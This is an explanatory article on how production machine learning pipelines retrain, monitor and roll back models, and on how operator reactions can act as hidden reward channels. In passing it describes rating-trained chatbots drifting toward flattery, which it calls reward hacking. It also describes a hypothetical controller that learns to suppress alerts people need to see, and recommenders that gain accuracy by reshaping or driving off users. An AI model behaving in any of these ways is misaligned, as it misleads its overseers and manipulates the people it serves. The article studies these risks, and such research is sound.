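# Automated retraining and monitoring rules as hidden reward channels in production machine learning

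## How deployed models are retrained, monitored and replaced

A hidden reward channel is a route by which people's reactions to a machine learning model's outputs make those outputs more or less likely in later versions of the model, although nobody chose this as a training goal. The term is not established, and this definition is a working one. Such channels can arise in production, where a model handles real payments, patients or conversations instead of test data. A model in production loses accuracy as the world changes and its training data becomes outdated, so companies retrain it, test the new version, release it and monitor it, largely by automatic rules. This practice is called machine learning operations, or MLOps. Most of the rules are for routine maintenance, but some feed people's reactions back into the model.

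An operator is anyone who runs, supervises or acts on a deployed model, such as an engineer, a fraud investigator, a clinician or a supervising user. An operator reaction is anything an operator does in response to the model's output, including accepting, rating, overriding or investigating the output, retraining the model, or taking it out of service.

### One payment model through a full cycle

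A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes, such as suspicious and ordinary card payments. Serving means running the model on live inputs. When a payment arrives, the model returns a score between 0 and 1, and a decision rule acts on the score. The rule might let payments below 0.6 through, block those above 0.95 and send the rest to a fraud investigator. These cut-offs are invented, but *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the travel site Booking.com, describes the same split between automatic action and human review.

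The system logs each payment with its features (the properties the model used, such as amount and country), its score and the action taken. Labelling later adds whether the payment was genuine or fraudulent. Some labels come from investigators who call the cardholder, and the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Credit card fraud detection system* explains that the system then uses these labels for learning. Other labels come from card issuers days or weeks later. Blocked payments never get a firm label, because nobody can observe what would have happened if they had gone through.

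A retraining trigger is the rule that starts a new training run. When the trigger works automatically, either on a schedule or in response to a measurement, engineers call this continuous training. The pipeline should first check the incoming data. Google Cloud's *MLOps* guide advises stopping the run if the data arrive in an unexpected format, so that people can investigate. The pipeline then trains a new model on recent data while the old one stays in use.

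Before the new model replaces the old one, it has to pass a release check. Google Cloud's guide recommends checking that the new model performs better than the current one on test data, and that its results are consistent across segments such as customer regions. If the team draws the test data from the same log as the training data, both contain only the payments that earlier decisions allowed someone to label, and a fault common to both sets will not lower the test result. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* that past decisions can bias the evaluation sample in this way.

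Live trials come next. In shadow mode, the new model scores every payment, but the old model's scores still decide what happens. In a canary, the new model decides for a small share of live traffic before full release. The canary is therefore the first stage at which the new model's outputs can influence an operator.

After release, monitoring measures the model continuously. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* lists response time and availability among the things the company tracks, along with the distribution of scores and the state of the input data. When a measure leaves its normal range, an alert goes to an engineer. (Fraud teams also call a flagged payment an alert.)

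Suppose the alert is for a jump in the number of payments scoring between 0.6 and 0.95. The automated system passes each of these to a human investigator, which is called an escalation. Investigators can check only a few cases a day, and the Fraud Detection Handbook warns that they may start ignoring flags after too many false alarms. A faulty release can therefore change both investigators' workload and how they respond to the model.

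If the fault is serious, the team rolls back to an earlier model version. Uber's platform does this automatically during a gradual release when error rates, response times or processor load pass a threshold. The failed version's log remains after the rollback, and unless someone removes those records, the next training run may include payments that the failed version selected for review.

### What starts a retraining run

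*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) describes choosing a retraining trigger as a trade-off between the cost of retraining and the harm from a stale model's mistakes. In practice, teams seldom calculate this trade-off. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) describes the common choices, fixed schedules and static drift thresholds, as simple but brittle. A third common trigger is a fall in measured accuracy.

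A scheduled pipeline retrains at fixed times, such as every night or every Monday, and needs no measurement. An accuracy trigger needs labels, which arrive late for fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that the operators of a real detection system had blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, and that most of the rest took up to a week or ten days. An accuracy figure for this morning's payments would therefore be based on very few confirmed frauds.

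Drift scores avoid the wait because they need only the inputs. Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation between its inputs and the correct answers. The best-known score, the population stability index, comes from consumer lending, where the delay is worse than in fraud: a bank that predicts default within twelve months has to wait twelve months to find out if it was right. The index compares how one feature spreads over a set of bins now with how it spread when the team built the model:

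PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q)

Here q is the share of cases in a bin when the model was built, p is the share now, and the sum runs over all bins. The two factors have the same sign in every bin, so no term is negative and a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another.

Suppose the feature in the payment model is whether the customer paid online or in a shop. Half the payments were online when the team built the model, and 80% are now. The online bin contributes (0.8 − 0.5) · ln(0.8/0.5), or about 0.141. The shop bin contributes (0.2 − 0.5) · ln(0.2/0.5), or about 0.275. The index is the sum of the two, about 0.42.

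A common rule of thumb treats population stability index values below 0.1 as no substantial change and values of 0.25 or more as a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) credits the rule to Lewis. The example is well above 0.25, which a shift from 50/50 to roughly 74/26 would be enough to reach. Some pipelines tie retraining directly to the index. In the prototype from *SmartMLOps Studio* (Jin, Su and Zhu, 2025), an index above 0.25 flags the model for retraining, and once a retraining run starts, the pipeline evaluates and deploys the result without manual intervention.

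This practice relies heavily on a rule of thumb. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that the fixed thresholds ignore sample size and the number of bins, although both affect the values that chance alone produces. The index becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one of the two periods. It also cannot distinguish a change in the customers from a change in the measurement. In their example, a new lender runs a credit check on everyone in the market to support its own advertising. Every applicant then has one more credit enquiry on file and looks riskier, although nobody's risk has changed.

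Inputs can also drift without a loss of accuracy. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, examined a public data set of 590,000 card transactions and found a clear shift in 190 of its 428 features, yet the model's performance did not consistently get worse. A loss of accuracy without input drift is more dangerous. If fraudsters change tactics without changing the distribution of inputs, a score computed from inputs alone does not change, and the team learns of the problem only when the delayed labels arrive.

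Researchers have not settled which retraining trigger works best. Dasari compared three over 3,933 simulated runs, each with a fixed allowance of retrainings. For models that stay frozen between retrainings, a fixed schedule beat both an error threshold and a statistical drift detector when drift was abrupt or gradual, by about 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on synthetic data. The error threshold used most of its allowance responding to noise before any drift had happened. Katalay, Dimandja and Masakuna (2025), in *A Multi-Criteria Automated MLOps Pipeline for Cost-Effective Cloud-Based Classifier Retraining*, reported results more favorable to drift triggers. Their combined score, which adds up several drift measures and the change in accuracy, matched the average accuracy of a fixed schedule with 1.4 retrainings instead of 3. The two results are compatible because Dasari tested how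 much accuracy each trigger achieved with a given allowance, while Katalay and colleagues tested how few retrainings suffice. Dasari's simulation also provides every label immediately, which fraud teams cannot count on in practice.

For hidden reward channels, the source of a trigger's input matters more than the trigger's accuracy. A calendar schedule uses no input from operators. An input drift score mainly reflects what customers do, unless operators change who the customers are. Measured accuracy depends on labels, and many of the payment model's labels are investigators' verdicts.

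### When a feedback loop becomes a reward channel

A feedback loop occurs when a model's outputs affect the data on which it, or its successor, later trains. Such loops are common in production, and many are harmless. Pagan and colleagues give the standard example of a lender that learns about repayment only from people it has lent to. They also show that loops can reduce bias. In one of their simulations, a recommender system initially underestimated one group's interest in an item, and data from its own recommendations gradually corrected the error.

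A feedback loop contains a reward channel only if it meets three conditions:

1. The model's output influences an operator's reaction.
2. The reaction changes the model's parameters, its training data or its survival, meaning whether that version stays in service.
3. The change favours outputs that drew the favourable reaction.

The payment model can meet the first two and fail the third. A score of 0.8 sends a payment to an investigator, so the output has influenced the reaction. The investigation yields a label that enters the training data, but what the next model learns from it depends on the cardholder's answer. If the cardholder confirms the payment as their own, the next model will tend to score similar payments lower, even though the high score led to an investigation. Getting investigated therefore does not by itself make high scores more likely. The loop can still do harm through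 sampling bias rather than reward, since low-scoring payments go unchecked and the frauds among them may never enter the data as frauds.

Now suppose that investigators, short of time, stop calling cardholders and confirm any payment that scores above 0.9. The score then influences the verdict, the verdict becomes the label, and the next model learns to give high scores to payments like those confirmed because of their high scores. All three conditions then hold. Neither the software nor the retraining rule has changed, so a diagram of the pipeline is not enough to determine whether a channel exists.

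"Hidden" here means hidden from the people who run the system. They may know every rule in the pipeline and still not have noticed what the rules jointly reward. (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, use the word differently, for an incentive that is hidden from the learning algorithm.)

### Five routes back into the model

An operator's reaction can return as a reward, a label, a filter on training data, a release decision or a retraining trigger.

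The reward route is the most direct, because the pipeline turns the reaction into a number and training adjusts the model to raise it. A company that does this with user ratings has chosen ratings as a goal, so that goal is not hidden, but ratings can also reward behaviour the company did not choose. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on a chatbot in production, describes models that predict whether a user will give a thumbs-up. Users often skipped the button when the chatbot asked a clarifying question and pressed it after a final answer, so the predictors favoured long answers over questions. Users also tended to press it at the end of a conversation, when saying thank you or good night, which tied the rating to flattery. The team concluded that training directly on these predictions invites reward hacking, where a model scores well on the measured reward in a way the designers did not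 intend.

The same team still used the predictions as one of several scores for ranking candidate responses and selecting the best. This is the filter route, in which the reaction affects which examples the next model learns from. The pressure is weaker but acts in the same direction, because responses that resemble well-rated ones are more likely to be selected. Complaints can also work as a filter. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025) describes an assistant for more than 30,000 NVIDIA employees, where three months of monitoring produced 495 negative samples. Even if each sample came from a different person, fewer than 2% of those employees supplied the evidence of what needed fixing.

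A label, such as the investigator's verdict on a payment, states the correct answer for a case, while a reward only grades the answer the model gave. Labels become a reward channel when the operator sees the model's output first and tends to agree with it, as in the example of the hurried investigators.

Release decisions belong to the outer loop, the process that compares, keeps, discards or adjusts whole models, as opposed to the training step inside each one. Uber's automatic rollback uses thresholds for errors, response times and processor load, none of which involve human judgement of the outputs. A fraud team could easily add such a judgement, for instance by releasing whichever candidate investigators override least often during the canary. This would select for models whose flags look convincing, whether or not the flags are right. The effect could accumulate over many releases, even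 if every training run used flawless labels.

The last route, the retraining trigger, determines how long the current version stays in service. In *Trace2Policy* (2026), a system for auditing shipping documents, human auditors review every case, software groups the errors they find, and five or more similar errors start an update. The update usually changes one or two decision rules, which the system then tests on past cases. This is a sound way to find faults while auditors check everything, but the design also allows cases the system decides with high confidence to bypass human review as accuracy improves. A confident error would then not be corrected or counted toward the five, so the faulty rule would stay in force.

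## Google's pipelines and the rules that trigger retraining, alerts and rollback

In the 2015 paper *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google warned about models that influence their own training data. They built on the programming concept of technical debt, the extra work a team faces later because it took shortcuts to move quickly, such as skipping tests or writing tangled code. They argued that machine learning systems have all the usual technical debt plus some of their own, and that the extra debt is hard to find because it arises from how whole systems interact and can't be seen by reading the code.

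Sculley and colleagues called a feedback loop direct when a model helps select its own training data, as the payment model does. In a hidden feedback loop, two systems influence each other through their effects on the world. They gave the example of a web page on which one system picks the products and another picks the reviews. Improving either system changes what visitors click on, and so changes the data the other learns from. The systems can belong to different companies. For example, a bug in one investment firm's trading model may change how a competitor's model bids.

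They also warned about undeclared consumers, systems that use a model's output without its maintainers knowing. Suppose a bank's customer-service department starts using the fraud score to decide which callers to answer first. Cardholders with high scores get through and report their frauds, some with low scores hang up before reporting theirs, and the next model trains on those reports. The fraud team would have no record of this loop.

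Sculley and colleagues recommended restricting access to guard against undeclared consumers. They suggested limiting direct feedback loops by adding some randomness to the model's decisions or by keeping part of the data free of the model's influence. They also recommended live monitoring with automatic responses, because waiting for a person to answer an alert can be too slow. One check compares the distribution of predicted labels with the distribution of observed labels. Another limits how often a system may take an action, such as marking messages as spam, and alerts a person when the system reaches the limit.

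The advice about randomness and protected data is still good, because following it yields labels that the model did not help to produce. Comparing predicted and observed labels is a much weaker defence against a hidden reward channel. If hurried investigators confirm whatever the model scores above 0.9, the observed labels move towards the predictions and the check's results improve. Sculley and colleagues did not claim much for this comparison, and noted that a model which always predicts the average would pass.

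### 3,000 pipelines and the models they never released

The 2015 paper drew on its authors' experience and contained no measurements of how often pipelines retrain. Xin, Miao and colleagues measured this in *Production Machine Learning Pipelines* (2021), using four months of records from 3,000 Google pipelines, which had trained more than 450,000 models for products such as advertising, maps and video recommendations. They included only pipelines that had deployed at least one model.

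The pipelines updated their models seven times a day on average. Most trained about one model a day, but a few very active pipelines raised the average, with 1.12% making more than 100 updates a day and some training close to a thousand models. At that pace nobody can inspect each new version by hand, so people rarely examine what the automatic rules favour.

Only one retraining in four led to a deployment, though Xin and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that about 80% of models were not deployed, which would make it one in five. They write that a pipeline may hold a model back because it performs no better than the previous one, because it fails a validation check, or because the deployment mechanism limits how often it accepts new models to avoid overloading the service.

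They found no dominant cause for the pattern. Limits on deployment frequency seemed unlikely to explain it, because training runs lasted longer on average than the gap between deployments. No single type of model was responsible. The data and training code changed about as often before deployed models as before undeployed ones. The code matched the previous run's in 84% of deployed cases and 85% of undeployed ones. Only about half of the pipelines contained steps for validating data or models, so the one-in-four figure is a poor measure of how strict Google's release checks were.

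Xin and colleagues counted the computation spent on undeployed models as waste and trained a classifier to predict which runs would end in a deployment. Skipping the unpromising runs could avoid half of this waste without losing any deployments. The classifier is another optimiser in the outer loop, and it learns from past release decisions. If those decisions reflected reviewers' tastes, it would tend to skip the kinds of model that reviewers reject. The risk was small here because the classifier used coarse features such as the model type, the overlap in training data and whether the code had changed.

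These figures come from one company and predate today's chatbots and coding agents. The records cover what the software did but contain little about the people around it.

### What engineers do by hand

For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024), Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers who maintained production models at companies of various sizes, recruiting them in 2021 and 2022. Retraining was mostly automatic, at intervals from an hour to several months, but none of the engineers reported a scientific method for choosing the interval. One described the choice as "finger to the wind". Another engineer's team started a new training run whenever the previous one finished, every three or four hours.

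Release involved far more human judgement. Engineers reviewed the results of each stage of a gradual rollout before approving the next. Before the first deployment, mature teams agreed with colleagues on a product metric, such as the share of users who click, and later promoted only changes that improved it. At a company that makes website-building software, the product team checked every model change for a statistically significant rise in subscriptions. Like user ratings, such a metric can reward behaviour that the company did not choose.

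People's reactions also influenced the tests. At one small company, every failed prediction went into a queue, three people reviewed the queue once a week, and analysts collected similar cases to add to the validation data. This is good practice, but it shapes the release check around failures that someone noticed. A wrong answer that looks right is unlikely to enter the queue, so later models get no extra testing on it.

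The clearest example in the interviews concerns alerts. Engineers received many false alarms, and one estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. An engineering manager at a large advertising company described a plan to reduce the load with a second model, which would decide whether to show an alert based on how often engineers had acted on alerts of that type.

This alerting model would meet all three conditions for a reward channel. Its output prompts a reaction, the reaction enters its data, and the types of alert that engineers act on become more likely to appear. The company chose engineers' actions as the signal, so the channel is only partly hidden, but it probably did not intend for a busy month to affect which alerts appear. If engineers ignore a type of alert because they have no time, the model shows it less often. Since they cannot act on alerts they never receive,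 that type would continue to look useless in the data unless the system still showed a few at random. Shankar and colleagues report no results from the plan, so it is evidence that companies consider such designs, not that this one caused harm.

Later studies suggest that alert overload persists. For *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, 70% of whom had encountered problems with models in production. Respondents found alert thresholds hard to set and complained of alert fatigue, and many still monitored by hand. Two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, so the survey is weak evidence about pipelines on Google's scale. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, which found that most production models had no monitoring.

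*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources. Existing tools largely automate data collection and problem detection, while people still do much of the configuration, investigation and response. The evidence that the tools work is limited. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 gave no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated it in live production. None of the 94 covered an entire production system. Because a reward channel runs through several parts of a system, a monitor on one part can easily miss it.

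### How a release check selects

A release check selects for everything that affects the score, including things the team did not mean to measure. Suppose a team trains four candidate models, scores them and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score is the sum of the model's true quality and how much reviewers happen to like its outputs for reasons unrelated to quality. Assume that these two parts are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1.

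The total has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The best of four random draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's total is about 1.03 × 1.41 = 1.46 above average. Because the two parts vary equally, each contributes half of this:

Expected gain in quality = expected gain in likeability = 1.46 / 2 ≈ 0.73 standard deviations

The check selects a model that is better than an average candidate, but also more likeable by the same amount. The gain in quality is smaller than the 1.03 the team would get from scoring quality alone. This can happen even if no candidate has learned anything about reviewers.

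Likeability builds up over many releases if the next candidates start from the winner's parameters and vary around them as before, with each round adding another 0.73. If the team instead trains every candidate from scratch on data that the winner did not influence, the gain stays at 0.73 however many rounds there are. Both arrangements exist, and in the Google records, pipelines that start training from an earlier model accounted for 9% of training runs.

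The one-in-four figure is an average over thousands of Google's pipelines, not the result of picking the best of four models. A new model typically has to beat its predecessor or meet a minimum standard. Some models go undeployed only because of limits on how often models can be deployed, and those limits need not select for anything. The model metrics that Xin and colleagues mention, such as average loss, also contain no term for what reviewers like. The illustration fits the companies in the interview study better, because people there approved each stage of a release. The exact form of the check matters less than whether the score includes the second term. A threshold that passed the top quarter of candidates on the same mixed score would raise each part by about 0.90.

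### Retrain-Alert-Rollback

Most research on drift asks only when to retrain. In a November 2026 study, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, added the other two responses that engineers use and set explicit rules for each. Their system, Retrain-Alert-Rollback, starts a retraining run only when three gates are open:

1. A drift detector has flagged a change.
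2. Enough of the planned training data has labels, by default 70%.
3. The current model's accuracy has fallen by a set amount from its level before the drift.

If the detector flags a change but one of the other gates is closed, the system raises an alert and keeps the current model in service. It also raises an alert when the detector flags nothing but accuracy or data quality looks somewhat poor. After an alert, the system tightens monitoring for a while and can retrain the model if the missing labels arrive.

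A retrained model then goes through a canary in two stages. It first handles a fifth of the cases, and later all of them while the old model scores the same cases in the background. The system rolls back if the new model is less accurate than the old one by more than a set margin, if it does worse than always guessing the most common class, or if the input data look corrupted. A model that survives both stages must pass one more test, based on the cases where exactly one of the two models is right:

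z = (cases only the new model got right − cases only the old model got right) / √(total number of such cases)

The new model replaces the current one if z is at least 1. This is a low threshold by scientific standards, since a model that is no better would meet it about 16% of the time.

After a rollback, the system enters a hold and normally may not retrain until it ends. If poor accuracy caused the rollback, the hold is soft, and a severe further loss of accuracy can end it early. Corrupted data leads to a hard hold, which a loss of accuracy cannot end, because a model retrained on corrupted data would learn the corruption. The hard hold ends when the inputs have been clean for long enough or when a time limit expires.

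To compare this system with simpler ones, Sadeghian and colleagues calculated a net utility:

U = correct predictions − (C_r × retrainings) − (C_a × alerts) − (C_b × rollbacks)

C_r, C_a and C_b are the penalties for one retraining, one alert and one rollback, in units where the penalty for a wrong prediction is 1. By default, the penalty for an alert is 5% of that for a retraining, to account for the reviewer's time, and the penalty for a rollback is 20%. Suppose a model gets 8,000 cases right with two retrainings, ten alerts and one rollback. With C_r = 100, the utility is 8,000 − 200 − 50 − 20 = 7,730. With C_r = 1, the utility is 7,997.3, and the three responses hardly affect the result.

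The study used 13 data streams and six baselines. Eight streams were public recordings, and the team made the other five by adding drift or corruption to public recordings. The table gives the mean utility in thousands on three of the streams, with the penalty for retraining set to 1. The forest stream contains data on types of tree cover, the insect stream contains sensor data that changes abruptly, and the electricity stream contains a period of corrupted data followed by real drift.

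| Policy | What it does | Forest | Insects | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-Response | Never changes the model | 237.1 | 171.6 | 25.0 |
| Alert-Only | Raises alerts, never changes the model | 237.1 | 171.6 | 25.0 |
| Always-Retrain | Retrains at fixed intervals | 392.0 | 194.1 | 31.7 |
| Binary | Retrains whenever the detector flags drift | 401.2 | 187.0 | 31.1 |
| Rollback-Only | Binary plus the canary | 382.6 | 174.6 | 28.1 |
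| Cost-Aware Binary | Binary, but only if the expected gain covers the price | 405.2 | 187.0 | 31.6 |
| Retrain-Alert-Rollback | All the rules above | 372.4 | 189.8 | 31.3 |

The full system did not perform best overall. At this penalty per retraining, one of the two policies that retrain freely had the highest or joint highest utility on every stream, excluding Cost-Aware Binary. Cost-Aware Binary beat the full system on 10 of 13 streams. The full system did better when the penalty was high. On four streams it beat all three of No-Response, Always-Retrain and Binary, but only within a range of penalties. On the electricity stream, this range was about 41 to 1,013 wrong predictions per retraining. The full system also retrained unnecessarily less often than Binary. Over 30 runs on one stream with a single added drift, it retrained 60 times before the drift began, compared with 510 times for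 Binary.

The canary did surprisingly badly. When retraining carried a low penalty, switching the canary off inside the full system raised utility on 11 of 13 streams, lowered it on one and made no difference on the last. Removing the canary also disabled rollback, because every rollback starts from a canary stage. On the forest stream, the system retrained about 61 times per run with the canary and 99 times without it, and the extra retraining raised utility. Even on a stream with subtle corruption, which the team designed to show the value of rollback, the full system scored well below the policies that kept retraining.

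This is weak evidence against canaries in live systems. The test counted every error equally, but a real canary is partly meant to stop the rare release that would do serious damage. Sadeghian and colleagues also concluded that their original prices, from 0.1 to 5, were too low for the cost of responses to matter much. The result still shows that a release check can reject many models that would have been improvements, even when it scores them only on accuracy.

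### Who has a reason to raise fewer alerts

The gates, the canary and the holds in Retrain-Alert-Rollback depend on drift, labels, accuracy and data quality. None of its rules uses the prices, which the researchers apply only afterwards, when they calculate the utility. Doubling the price of an alert would therefore lower the utility without changing the number of alerts. Of the six baselines, only Cost-Aware Binary uses a price when it acts, and it uses only the price of retraining.

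A learned controller is different because it adjusts its behaviour to its reward. The Drift-Aware Retraining Engine, or DARE, from *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (November 2026), chooses after each batch of data whether to update the model or wait. For each action it estimates the reward from current measures of drift and performance, adds a bonus for uncertainty so that it tries actions it knows little about, and takes the action with the higher total. Its reward is:

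reward = change in performance − weighted training time − penalty for updating + bonus for waiting while drift is low

The main experiment ran without the optional penalty for unfairness. The reward includes no penalty for alerts and no ratings, overrides or other human reactions, and DARE cannot raise alerts.

In a test on predicting late arrivals from a stream of flight records, DARE updated the model in 1.6% of decision windows and spent 88% less time on updates than a schedule that updated every tenth batch. Its F1 score, which combines the share of late flights the model catches with the share of its warnings that are right, was also higher (0.207 against 0.172). The underlying model was poor under every policy, with a balanced accuracy close to chance, so the experiment is better evidence about the controller than about predicting flight delays.

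A small change in what a controller is rewarded for can change how often it acts by a factor of 20. When the researchers rewarded gains in plain accuracy instead of gains in F1, updates rose from about 8 to about 169 per run, and F1 fell from 0.229 to 0.181. Most flights are on time, so accuracy mainly reflects the easy cases.

If someone gave DARE the ability to raise alerts and subtracted a penalty for each one from its reward, the controller would be rewarded for alerting less and might learn not to report problems that a person ought to see. The served model, which predicts the flight delays, would not gain the same incentive because it is optimised separately. It learns by reducing its prediction errors on labelled flights, and the alert penalty is not part of that calculation.

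They can still become connected through the outer loop. If the controller can also replace models, and its reward falls when a version triggers many alerts, it may learn to replace such versions sooner. Versions that trigger few alerts would then stay in service longer, whether they work well or have faults that are hard to detect. Each training step would still optimise only for correct predictions, but selection between versions would favour those with few alerts. Neither study tested this arrangement.

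### Recorded data cannot react

Neither study could have found a reward channel, because the models' predictions could not affect the data. The streams in Retrain-Alert-Rollback are fixed recordings of weather, electricity prices, flights and similar data. Where the team added drift or corruption, it fixed the position in advance, and labels arrived after a constant delay regardless of what the model predicted. Nobody acted on the alerts, so Alert-Only made exactly the same predictions as No-Response. DARE also replayed recorded data, and its developers acknowledge that this leaves out the effects of live use.

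The experiments were therefore designed without the first condition for a reward channel, which is that the model's output influences an operator's reaction. Sadeghian and colleagues mention in their ethics discussion that automated retraining can entrench feedback loops, but their experiments could not measure this.

The same rules could give a different result with live reviewers. Suppose the old and new models disagree on 40 payments in the canary's final test, and each is right on 20. Then z is 0 and the old model stays. But in live use, investigators would see only the new model's verdicts at this stage, because the old model runs in the background. If they wrongly accept the new model's verdict on five of the 20 payments it got wrong, the count becomes 25 to 15, z rises to about 1.58, and the new model replaces the old one despite being no better.

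## When repeated retraining rewards a model for changing its surroundings

A model can raise its score by predicting its surroundings better, or by changing them so that they become easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues tested when learning algorithms start to change their surroundings, using small simulations in which the data react to the learner, unlike the recorded streams in the Retrain-Alert-Rollback study. Ordinary training almost never led to this, but adding an outer loop that copied the best-scoring learners often did, even though the researchers had not changed how learners were scored.

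"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" defines auto-induced distributional shift as a change in a model's input data caused by the model's own outputs. The shift can be welcome, as when a good collision-warning system makes collisions rarer in its own data. It is unwelcome when a news recommender becomes more accurate because readers with unpredictable tastes have left.

An incentive is *present*, in their terminology, if some behaviour would raise the learner's score. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn that behaviour more often than chance. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way. For the news recommender, an incentive to drive some readers away is present whenever those readers are harder to predict than others. If the training signal never reflects how recommendations affect who comes back, the incentive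 stays hidden. A process that compares whole recommenders after a period of use can reveal it, though the behaviour may still be too hard to learn.

"Hidden" in the paper's title therefore means hidden from the learner, not from the people who run the system. In these terms, a reward channel that works through an outer loop is an incentive that the loop has revealed to the learner without anyone noticing.

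### Two tests with a tempting wrong answer

In the prediction test, the learner receives no inputs and predicts two random numbers at every step. Both targets have a mean of 0, and for simplicity we assume both have a variance of 1. The penalty is the squared error. The surroundings react only if the prediction for the second target is above 0.5, which makes the first target exactly 0 at the next step.

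The intended answer is to predict 0 for both targets. The expected squared error of a prediction is the target's variance plus the squared distance between the prediction and the target's mean, so this answer has an expected error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step. A learner that always predicts 0 for the first target and just over 0.5 for the second has no error on the first and an expected error of about 1 + 0.25 on the second, for a total of about 1.25. Its expected error is above 2 only on the opening step, when it is about 2.25 because the first target has not yet changed.

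Ordinary training leaves the incentive to reduce later error hidden, because gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts each prediction to reduce the current error. If p is the prediction for the second target, its expected error is 1 + p², which is lowest at p = 0. The reduction in error on the first target comes one step later, so it does not enter the calculation.

The other test uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward. The agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move:

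| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns 1/2 more in the current round, whatever the previous move was, while cooperating adds 1 to the reward in the next round. An agent that always defects therefore averages −1/2, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues gave future rewards a weight of zero in training, so an agent passes the test by defecting. Regular cooperation would mean that training had responded to an effect it was supposed to ignore.

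### Why copying the best performers reveals the incentive

Population-based training runs many learners side by side. After each interval of ordinary training, it scores them and overwrites the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. It then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Engineers use the method to find good settings, but it also copies the learners' parameters, so it selects for behaviour too.

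In the prediction test, random noise in the targets occasionally pushes a learner's second prediction above 0.5. Gradient descent will pull it back, but until it does, the learner's error on the first target disappears. If the learner is scored during that time, its expected error is close to 1.25, compared with about 2 for the others, and the outer loop is likely to copy it. No learner has to calculate anything about the future. Population-based training scored only the last step of each interval, and that score already included the benefit of the earlier prediction.

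This also explains why population size matters. Suppose each learner moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards every new observation. Its predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.23 and are above 0.5 about 1.5% of the time. A population of 10 learners usually has none above 0.5 to copy, while a population of 1,000 has about 15.

Krueger and colleagues found this pattern in both tests. Learners almost always passed without an outer loop, but often failed with population-based training and a large population. Failure was more common when the intervals between copying steps were short, because the outer loop copied more often and gradient descent had less time to undo the result.

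Agents sometimes cooperated even when the outer loop acted after every step. This is harder to explain, because the loop's horizon was then no longer than the agents'. In one example, five agents all cooperate and earn 0. One switches to defecting, earns 1/2, and the outer loop copies it over another agent. In the next round the original defector earns −1/2, because it is now defecting after a defection, while its copy earns 1/2. One round later both earn −1/2, less than the three remaining cooperators, so the outer loop copies a cooperator over a defector. Each agent's score depends partly on the circumstances its own earlier moves created, so selection favours behaviour that creates good circumstances.

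Two control experiments distinguished between these explanations. In one, the outer loop adjusted parameters to raise total reward over the interval instead of copying winners. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one step, so a longer horizon is enough to reveal the incentive.

The other control had no outer loop. It used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually takes the one with the higher estimate. In three of the five runs in the main text, the agent kept cooperating in about 80–90% of rounds. This is probably because an agent's current move usually matches its previous one. Most of its defections follow defections and earn −1/2, while most of its cooperative moves follow cooperation and earn 0. Averaging these rewards makes cooperation look about as good as defection, although defection gives a higher reward in any given round.

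This finding is weaker than it first appears. According to the paper's appendix, 10 of 30 Q-learning runs failed, all of them after the researchers had placed the agent in the favourable state and given it an invented memory of a bad defection. Without this setup, the agent always learned to defect. The results with population-based training did not depend on such a setup, so they are better evidence that an outer loop can change what a system learns.

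### A simulated news site, and a remedy that failed there

The third experiment, which was closer to a product, simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step a user arrived, the recommender chose an article for the top position, and the user clicked on something. Seeing the top article always raised that user type's interest in its topic. Users of that type also became more or less likely to return, depending on how much they liked the article. The recommender was trained only to predict clicks.

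Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with 20 learners each, and each learner had its own copy of the site. In one half of the comparison, the outer loop replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. It did not tune any settings, so any difference came from copying alone. With copying, accuracy rose faster, and the mix of users and their interests changed faster too. Users' interests also changed more in total. After a few hundred steps, a site typically had only one type of user left.

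A more accurate recommender might change its users more, just because it shows them more of what they like, so the researchers compared learners at equal accuracy. Copying was associated with larger shifts in users above 60% accuracy and smaller shifts below it. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive. Some shift was built into the simulation, and the pattern depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users and on their loyalty changing faster than their interests. The experiment is therefore evidence that selection can amplify an existing influence on users, but it does not show how large the effect would be on a real site.

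The proposed remedy was context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit of an agent's cooperation then goes to the next agent to arrive, so cooperating lowers an agent's rank instead of raising it. Context swapping brought the results of both tests close to those without an outer loop, except that with ten agents and copying after every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative. It also stopped every Q-learning failure.

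On the news site, context swapping had no significant effect on the shift when used with copying, and it slowed learning when used without it. The researchers think the copies of the site had become so different that a good recommender for one was a poor one for another. This is a serious limitation because real customer groups also differ from each other and react differently over time.

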